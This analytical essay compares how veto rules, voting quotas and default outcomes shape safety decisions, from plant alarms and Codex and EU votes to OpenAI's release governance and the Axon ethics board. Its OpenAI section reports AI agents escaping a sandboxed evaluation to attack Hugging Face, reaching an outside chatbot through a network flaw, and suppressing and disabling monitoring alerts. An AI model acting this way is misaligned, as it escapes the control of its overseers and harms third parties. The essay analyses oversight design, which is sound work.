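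Operators who have restarted a plant after twenty false alarms may start to disable the alarm. If they disable a one-out-of-two system for more than 0.02% of the time, about 1.75 hours a year, it misses more emergencies than a two-out-of-three system that is always on. A sensitive veto can therefore protect less well than a moderate one that people are willing to leave switched on.

People often bypass safety devices. The HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, estimated in 2006 that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. A guard that interrupts safe work feels like a false alarm to the person at the machine. Bypassing it saves time every day, while the accident it guards against may never happen.

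The oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers. Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the rig's general alarm was set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

Better voting cannot prevent every false alarm. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a generator that shut down although only one of its three safety controllers had failed. Two-out-of-three voting keeps a machine running only if the healthy controllers stay synchronised and in contact. Otherwise the system is designed to shut down, which is safe but gives operators another reason to distrust it.

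Many industrial companies give every worker a veto, called stop-work authority. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had it, yet work continued after a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings. Workers often don't use it. The RAD Group, an American training firm, surveyed workers in several industries and reported in 2011 that they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. These were self-reports, so the true figure may be lower.

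If members of the committee of five vetoed only 40% of the dangers they recognised, 14.5% of dangerous proposals would pass, compared with 7.8% if they vetoed half. False alarms make this worse, because a worker who has annoyed everyone by stopping a job needlessly is less likely to stop the next one.

A committee can keep a veto effective by making it easy to use and brief. Suppose any one of the five members can pause a proposal for a week, but the committee rejects it only if a second member also objects. If nobody changes their mind, the committee pauses 67% of safe proposals but rejects only 26%, and 0.67% of dangerous proposals eventually pass. That is about twenty times the rate under a permanent single-member veto that members use every time they object, but a small fraction of the rate if they use that veto only two times in five. The pause also gives a lone objector a week to find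 evidence that might persuade a colleague.

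## Codex and the EU's votes on genetically modified crops: consensus, deadlock and defaults

When members of an international committee disagree, sometimes for decades, the result depends on the committee's default, much as a reactor's response to conflicting instrument readings depends on what its engineers decided in advance.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint programme of the UN's food and health agencies, sets international food standards and tries to adopt them by consensus, without a vote. Members who stay silent are taken to consent, as were participants on the call before the Challenger launch.

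Codex passes most of its business by consensus. At its July 2012 session in Rome, it adopted more than 270 limits on pesticide residues and over 150 provisions on food additives. The US delegation's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (USDA, 2012) mentions votes on only one substance. If each of the 144 countries present had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a draft, at least one would object about three quarters of the time. Delegations therefore have to settle or drop most of their objections. In 2012, for example, the United States and the European Union agreed to send some disputed additive provisions back to a committee.

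### Ractopamine

Codex voted on maximum residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. These limits are the largest amounts of the drug that meat may contain. Independent experts convened by the UN agencies had concluded that residues at the proposed levels would not affect human health, but the limits had been stuck at Step 8, the last stage of the Codex procedure, since 2010.

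At the 2011 session, some governments wanted to adopt the limits, while others wanted to stop the work or leave the limits where they were. The arguments were much the same as the year before, according to the session report (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). At least one delegation also complained of irregularities in an informal process meant to produce a consensus. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the US agriculture department both blamed "political considerations" for the deadlock.

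The two sides disagreed about what the evidence had to show. The US delegation thought the expert evaluations had settled nearly all the scientific questions and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. But the EU also made a scientific argument. According to the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found too little data to propose any limit, so it could not rule out a risk to health. More discussion among delegates was unlikely to resolve a disagreement between two expert bodies about whether the data were good enough.

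In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Three votes followed:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by secret ballot | 92 | 41 |
| Proceed to a vote on the limits | 68 | 64 |
| Adopt the limits | 69 | 67 |

Seven countries abstained on the last question, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If Codex had required a majority of all participants, including those that abstained, as American review boards do, the 69 votes in favour out of 143 would have been three too few.

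The second vote mattered as much as the third, because a simple majority used it to end the search for consensus. A member of Codex therefore has no true veto, but it can delay a standard for as long as most other members are willing to wait, which is usually a long time. An American feed industry group, quoted in All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012), called the ractopamine vote only the third in Codex's 49 years. Residue limits for another drug, a growth hormone for dairy cows, had been waiting at Step 8 since 1995, and the 2012 session sent them back for a new scientific review.

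The 69–67 vote is very weak evidence that Codex's ractopamine limits are safe. By Condorcet's formula, if each delegation were right 60% of the time, the odds that the majority was right would be only 2.25 to 1. Laplace's method puts the chance that the majority was wrong at 43%. Both calculations overstate the support the vote gives, because they assume that governments voted on the evidence. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* described the result as a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada. The scientific case for the limits rests on the expert committee's work.

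The dispute continued even after the vote. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, and the EU still opposed the drug. The Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted the standard by a majority of "merely two votes" and called consensus a fundamental principle of the organisation. Even the United States, which had won the vote, said that voting should be a rare exception.

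Codex standards do not replace national law, so governments could still refuse the meat. But the standard made it easier for exporters to challenge a refusal, because the World Trade Organization's food safety agreement recognises Codex as a reference. After the vote, a government that banned ractopamine could no longer point to the lack of an international limit and had to defend being stricter than the standard.

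### Genetically modified food and feed in the EU

The EU has a formal procedure for disagreement, which it uses constantly for genetically modified (GM) crops. A company needs authorisation under a 2003 regulation to sell GM soya or maize in the EU as food or animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first gives a scientific opinion on safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of officials from the member states.

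The committee approves the draft by the same qualified majority as the Council of the European Union, which is 15 states with 65% of the population. Rejecting the draft takes the same majority against it. Any other result counts as "no opinion", and the Commission can then take the draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again under the same thresholds. If that committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the authorisation itself.

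Suppose twelve states with 45% of the population vote yes, ten states with 30% vote no, and five states with 25% abstain. The supporters fall short of both thresholds, so the committee has not approved the crop. The opponents are even further from rejecting it, since they would need five more states and more than twice the population. The committee therefore gives no opinion, and the Commission can authorise the crop.

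Abstentions do not count as support for a crop, but in practice they help it get approved. A government whose voters dislike GM food can abstain, let the authorisation go ahead and leave the Commission to take the blame.

In a review of the procedure published in April 2015, the European Commission reported that it had adopted its GM food and feed authorisations without a favourable opinion from the member states since the 2003 regulation took effect. According to the review, the return of the file to the Commission was meant to be exceptional but had become the norm. The EU had by then authorised 58 GM organisms for food and feed. Two days after the review was published, the Commission granted ten more authorisations and renewed seven.

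Along with the review, the Commission proposed letting each government restrict or ban the use of authorised GM food and feed for reasons other than the risks EFSA had assessed. The European Parliament rejected this in October 2015 by 577 votes to 75. Many members feared that it would be unworkable or bring back border controls within the EU's single market. A separate 2015 directive lets governments ban the growing of an authorised crop, but not its import.

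In 2017, the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each state voted. It said that in 2015 and 2016 it had been obliged to adopt 17 authorisations of sensitive products, such as GM organisms and the weedkiller glyphosate, on which the member states had taken no position.

Ignoring abstentions would not always break a deadlock. In the example above, supporters would have twelve of the 22 remaining states and 60% of their population, still just short of the required 55% of states and 65% of population. Publishing the votes might do more, because voters at home could see a tactical abstention. Neither the 2015 proposal on food and feed nor the 2017 one is known to have become law by late 2026.

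### The same votes under two defaults

To see how much the default matters, suppose the committee of five copies the EU's procedure, so that four yes votes approve a proposal, four no votes reject it and any other result counts as no opinion. Each member is still right 80% of the time.

| Result of the vote | Dangerous proposals | Safe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| At least four yes votes | 0.67% | 73.7% |
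| No opinion | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| At least four no votes | 73.7% | 0.67% |

If the default is refusal, the committee approves 0.67% of dangerous proposals and blocks 26% of safe ones. If the default is approval, it approves 26% of dangerous proposals and blocks 0.67% of safe ones. The members, their evidence and their votes are the same in both cases, but two members who vote no can stop a proposal only if the default is refusal.

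Under these assumptions, a deadlock is equally likely for dangerous and safe proposals, so it is not evidence of danger or safety. The best default then depends only on how common dangerous proposals are and how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. If one proposal in ten is dangerous, refusal is the better default when a false approval is more than nine times as bad as a false rejection. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, refusal is better only when a false approval is more than 999 times as bad.

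This gives a reasonable defence of the Commission's practice. The crops that reach the committee have already passed EFSA's assessment, which should make dangerous ones rare. The Commission may also doubt that the no votes are strong evidence about safety, since its 2015 review found that governments' reasons, though sometimes scientific, mostly reflected national debates. But this defence depends on EFSA being right. If EFSA wrongly clears a crop, the member states can correct the mistake only with a qualified majority against the crop, which their committees were not producing.

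### One objection in the US Senate

Lawmaking also has a default, because a veto over a new safety law leaves the existing rules in place. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

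The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz said he shared concerns about AI safety and was working on another bill on catastrophic risk. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a federal law that also dealt with the growing patchwork of state laws. He added that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". That is a fair objection to passing a major bill without full debate, though delay also has a downside when companies are releasing models in the meantime.

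The Senate needed unanimous consent to require reviews, so a single objector allowed models to be released without them. If a committee had instead needed unanimous consent to release a model, a single objector would have kept it off the market.

An objection to unanimous consent is weaker than a permanent veto. When a senator blocked a bill on children's online safety this way, Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* noted that the objection "did not defeat the legislation" but closed the fastest route to passing it. The slower route is also hard, because ending debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes a bill that passed the House of Representatives by 417 votes to 3 but failed in the Senate, where 57 senators voted to advance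 it.

The slower route had not produced an AI law either. On the day of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. As of 18 November, the federal AI safety bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) were still proposals. Later that month, Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

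The proposals would create different defaults. Under Warner's bill, as Roll Call describes it, the board would see a model before release, but the description mentions no requirement for the board's approval. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with supporters in both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A model would stay on the market until the secretary made that finding, so the government would bear the burden of proof, and disagreement among officials about the danger would favour the developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reverse the burden and favour caution when officials disagreed, by barring the release of superintelligent systems and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency existed.

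### The case for consensus and the case against it

Consensus makes a majority deal with objections it could otherwise ignore. Some of the Arizona juries that needed only six of eight votes were dismissive of holdouts, but a committee that needs everyone's consent cannot reach a decision without them.

Consensus also builds acceptance, which matters most to bodies that cannot enforce their decisions. Many countries base their food laws on Codex standards, but they do so by choice, and the EU kept opposing ractopamine after losing the vote. The United States may have had a practical reason to call for consensus after winning, since it could be in the minority next time.

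A member who is sure to object to a decision can also gain power over whether the risk is assessed at all. In 2012, the EU and others opposed asking the UN agencies' experts to evaluate zilpaterol, a veterinary drug. They argued that an evaluation would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus on any limits. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before the scientists had assessed it. Codex put zilpaterol on the list for evaluation, after legal advice that drugs meeting the criteria had always been included. Had the objectors won, the threat of a veto would have kept Codex from learning whether the drug was safe. A committee can avoid this by not letting any member's objection stop an evaluation.

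Agreement can also make a text vague, because every signatory has to accept it. On the day Cruz blocked the Senate bill, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a joint commitment on AI. They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted by Roll Call, and that it "may make sense" to turn the commitment's steps into law over time. Executives who disagree about regulation can all sign such sentences. Without the earlier drafts, it is hard to tell whether bargaining weakened the text or nobody had proposed anything stronger.

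A committee can limit hold-outs by switching to a vote after a fixed period, as some American states do by accepting a divided civil verdict after six hours. The quota for that vote determines how many objectors it takes to block a decision. Under Codex's simple majority, 67 opponents could not stop the ractopamine limits. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 yes and no votes, and the limits would have stayed at Step 8.

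## OpenAI's release decisions: advice, a chief executive's choice and a board that can halt

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to release a new AI model after hearing from staff advisers, and a committee of the board can stop the release. Leaving the decision to one person avoids the deadlocks that can last for years over food standards or crops, where no single government decides for all of them.

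The written procedure is in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical capability if it would create an unprecedented one. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

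### From test results to a release

A model that might reach one of these thresholds goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the planned safeguards. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or recommend stronger ones.
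4. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed. The framework sets no quorum or approval quota because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The group's reliability therefore depends on how the chair uses the members' views. If each of five members is right 80% of the time and judges independently, a chair who follows the majority wrongly clears 5.8% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for a chair who follows only their own judgment. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require a record of who disagreed.

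The SAG's recommendation is advisory. Officials at an American university can overrule its review board only to stop research, but OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the SAG either to release a model or to withhold it. Approval therefore depends on one person's vote, rather than a majority or unanimity. A chief executive who ignores the advice and judges both safe and unsafe models correctly 80% of the time would approve 20% of unsafe models and reject 20% of safe ones. If release also required the agreement of the SAG's chair, and the chair were equally accurate and erred independently, false approvals would fall to 4% and false rejections would rise to 36%.

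Leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) before a particular model comes up for review, so it cannot pick them for their views on that model. Jerald Mason, by contrast, could choose whom to poll on the night before the Challenger launch, and he polled only the managers. But a SAG member who often recommends against release still depends on leadership for reappointment.

The framework also commits the SAG to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible when two safeguards work equally well. But if the advisers soften their advice to avoid delay, and the chief executive then weighs the delay again, it counts twice in the decision.

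The SAG advises on other questions, but it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Because the chair can make that decision alone, one person's mistake could let a model skip the later steps.

### Why the advisers cannot filibuster

The framework states that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the US Senate, a filibuster blocks a bill by prolonging debate. The clause prevents the SAG from similarly blocking a release by asking for one more study or failing to meet.

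OpenAI does not explain the clause, but there is a reasonable case for it. A committee whose consent is required can block a proposal by doing nothing, even if no member thinks the proposal is dangerous. The clause also keeps responsibility with one person, who cannot blame a committee for a release or a delay. And leadership sometimes has to act fast, for example to withdraw a model after someone discovers a dangerous flaw.

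The drawback is that a release no longer has to wait for advice. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that the chief executive and the SAG's chair are each right 80% of the time. If the chief executive judges a model safe, the chance that it is dangerous is 1 in 37. If the chair independently agrees, it falls to 1 in 145. In this example, skipping the advice makes an approved model about four times as likely to be dangerous. The difference is smaller if both rely on the same test report.

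Urgency rarely justifies a clause this broad. An emergency usually calls for stopping a model, and the framework already has a fast track in which the SAG urgently handles reports of risks that develop quickly. OpenAI could let leadership stop or restrict a model without the SAG but require the group's advice before a release. Leadership would still decide whether to release the model. The SAG could delay a release only until it gave its opinion, and a deadline could limit that delay.

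### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

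Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. Two of the concessions directly affect releases. The SSC, which answers to the nonprofit and its mission, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests, only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

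The second concession changes the loss ratio. Suppose a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm, and a needless delay would harm the public by one unit and stockholders by another nine. The ratio is 1,000 if directors count only the public's loss and 100 if they also count the stockholders' loss. If one proposal in ten is dangerous, the committee of five should require five yes votes in the first case and four in the second.

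The first concession gave the SSC more power than it has in the April 2025 framework, under which the committee reviews decisions and the full board can reverse them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

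The testimony shows that the committee reviews at least some models before release and doesn't just receive reports, but not how good it is at finding danger. A majority of five members who are each right 80% of the time would wrongly halt about two safe models in every thirty, so both delays could have been mistakes. Kolter also spoke of requests, which leadership may have accepted because the delays were short. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would respond to an order to cancel an important release.

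The SSC's voting rule is not public, nor are the dates of the two requests, the models concerned or the reasons. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a document it adopted by unanimous written consent, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release it. OpenAI has not said which actions count as "safety and security" decisions. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to oversight.

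The missing quota matters a great deal. Suppose the SSC has five members and reviews every model the chief executive wants to release, and that everyone judges independently and is right 80% of the time.

| SSC members who must agree to halt a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.006% | 74% |
| Three of five | 1.2% | 25% |
| All five | 13% | 20% |

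If the SSC had to be unanimous to halt a release, it would add little to the chief executive's judgment, which lets through 20% of unsafe releases. Unanimity protects against false approvals only when every member must agree to approve.

It also matters whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee halts it. Not For Private Gain describes the SSC's power as "an effective approval right", which could mean either. The two rules would work alike if all five members always voted. But if two are absent and three votes are still required, the chief executive and the committee together release 9.8% of dangerous models when the three votes are needed to halt a release, and 0.16% when they are needed to approve it.

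| | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Staff whom leadership appoints; the chair decides | One person | Members of the nonprofit's board |
| How many must agree | No stated quota | One | Not public |
| What happens if they do not | Leadership can decide anyway | No release | Unclear; perhaps the release goes ahead |
| Who can overrule | The chief executive | The SSC or the board | No known body inside OpenAI |

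The SSC's independence depends on its members. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements gave the nonprofit a year from the restructuring to have a second director who sat only on its own board. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He could be that second director, but it is unclear from his announcement whether he also sits on the corporation's board.

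### Who decided to keep testing before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet connection. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the decisions that came before the attack from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports:

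- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff who were responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

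About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents then joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Only the staff who responded and those who resumed the tests are known to have decided anything at these points. It is not public whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes or whether the SAG played any part. The written procedure may not have required anyone to consult either body. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI is about to deploy. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

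A higher approval quota for releases would have made no difference, because nobody was deciding on a release. Giving each responder the power to stop the evaluation might not have helped on 27 June either, since the advice was that nobody needed to stop it.

The restart on 7 July is a better candidate for outside approval, because the evaluation had already stopped and OpenAI could have kept it off until somebody outside the team agreed to restart it. An outsider who examined the evidence independently and was right 80% of the time would have blocked four in five dangerous restarts, but one who read only the team's summary would probably have repeated the team's mistake. OpenAI also lacked better evidence, as it has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

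OpenAI has since set its monitors to alert security staff and stop the work automatically if they detect that a research model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. It has also built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An incident on 20 September shows why the automatic stop matters. An agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, mostly because people were still investigating and deciding what to do. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

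### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would delay the run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical around the same time. It began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

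Under the framework, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on release. OpenAI has announced both decisions in the company's name, and the SSC's part in them is not public.

The designation was the cautious decision, and OpenAI did not need a strict voting rule to reach it. But the next Critical model may be harder to recognise. If the SAG's chair decides alone and is right 80% of the time, OpenAI will miss 20% of Critical models. If any one of five equally accurate members, judging independently, could declare a model Critical until further tests, it would miss 0.03%. The members would also raise a false alarm for 67% of the other models, which would be a serious problem if each alarm stopped development but a minor one if it only led to more tests.

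OpenAI's actions after the designation are more open to criticism. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that the company designated Astra as Critical without first updating the framework, and that it improvised the safeguards when it needed them. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's files.

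OpenAI can answer that it did pause, and that safeguards count as specified once it has chosen and described them, wherever it describes them. Both readings are possible because the framework leaves the standard to OpenAI's judgment. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then say so publicly, remain more protective than that developer and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. The framework does not require the SSC's consent for this.

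A unanimity rule for releasing Astra would have mattered only if a member of the SAG or the SSC had objected, and no such objection is public. A rule governing exceptions could have mattered more. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted somebody outside the shuttle programme to control all waivers. A similar rule at OpenAI would require the SSC's approval before development of a Critical model resumed or leadership relaxed any promise in the framework. The SSC's current powers may already allow it to require its approval in these cases.

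### The release that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

It is not publicly known which body, if any, made the decision. If the chief executive made it, requiring more votes to approve a release would have changed nothing, because the chief executive's required approval was already missing. If a majority could have overruled the chief executive, the model might have been released. Requiring one particular person's consent can therefore reduce risk as well as increase it.

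If the SSC stopped the model, this would be its first publicly known halt and the best evidence so far that the committee can stop a release that leadership wants. If leadership stopped it, the decision would reveal little about the SSC. It would show that the chief executive can be cautious soon after a major incident, while investigators and the press are watching, but not how the same person would decide without a recent incident or that scrutiny.

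### A review before each stage

OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, but it is unclear whether the company has published it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described the framework in terms that match the April 2025 text, which is a weak sign that the old version still applied.

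OpenAI published a fuller account of its reviews, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The SAG may check these decisions, and the SSC oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

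Three successive reviews resemble Sah and Stiglitz's chain of managers. If each review passed 20% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, and the mistakes were independent, 0.8% of dangerous models and about half of safe ones would pass all three. If all three reviewers made the same mistakes, 20% of dangerous models would still pass. The real figure depends on how much evidence each stage adds. Staff use should add a good deal, because it shows how a model behaves in real work. A rejection at one stage can also lead to more tests instead of being final.

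However, the middle stage is itself dangerous, because models that OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. A false approval at that stage could do harm long before the chief executive considers a public release. Reviews between stages also cannot catch a failure within a stage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in the research stage. Requiring a safety case before training continues would fill part of this gap, provided that OpenAI also decides who must accept the case and who can reject it.

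According to the November account, any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the SAG also decides these cases when people disagree. This helps outsiders only if SAG members, whom leadership appoints, are willing to publish something that embarrasses leadership. Letting any single member publish an incident would protect better against concealment, though some incidents could reveal a weakness that attackers might use.

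### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain argues that the SSC may lack the staff, information and independence to use its power, not that it has too little power on paper. The lack of information is probably the most serious of these problems. If the SSC never hears of half the dangerous models that the chief executive approves, and judges the other half by majority vote, the two together release 10.6% of dangerous models instead of 1.2%. Similarly, Jesse Moore had the authority to stop the Challenger launch, but nobody told him what the engineers had said.

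The SAG, the chief executive and the SSC can also all receive the same faulty information. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during a review, all three would see the same reassuring record, and no voting rule among them could correct the error.

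The campaign also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it violates this framework. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework omits the promise to stop developing Critical models and does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, the five-step procedure is largely a voluntary commitment. OpenAI (2026) had already said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

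California sued OpenAI's corporation and its nonprofit on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, a judge could order changes to the company's practices, and the court's authority over OpenAI's leadership would not depend on its directors.

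An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These delays are evidence that the company sometimes gives up speed for safety, although most came after the breach.

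Christiano's position lies between the two sides. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly, and he asked the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is hard for outsiders to judge a developer this way if its SSC does not publish its voting rule or the reasons for its delays.

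OpenAI has also suggested that broad release makes AI safer because more people can then help society adapt to it, as seat belts and better roads made cars safer, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, withholding a safe model sacrifices safety as well as money, which changes the loss ratio and lowers the best approval quota. The argument is stronger for models whose harms society can see and correct than for one that could cause a catastrophe on its first day.

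Even a low loss ratio does not favour a single decision-maker over a committee, because a majority of five independent members makes fewer errors of both kinds. The better reasons for leaving the decision to a chief executive are speed and clear responsibility. OpenAI could keep most of both by requiring a second approval only for models it has designated High or Critical.

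## Other AI developers' committees and the ethics board at Axon

A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release even if the chief executive has overruled the staff advisers. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, had no similar check to back up its AI ethics board. That board was made up of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy, and the company was free to ignore their advice.

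In the spring of 2022, Axon consulted the board about a small pilot study of Taser-armed drones. Police would use them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) and *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

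On 2 June, less than ten days after the mass shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming in real time. Before the announcement, board members had pleaded with the company to pull back. On 6 June nine of them resigned, and Axon said it was halting the project, as reported in The Star's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as nine on ethics board resign* (2022).

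Eight members had voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it. Besides objecting to the drone, the nine wrote that Axon had broken its commitment to consult the board, and that they had warned the company for years against the kind of surveillance it was now proposing.

### What advice can achieve without a veto

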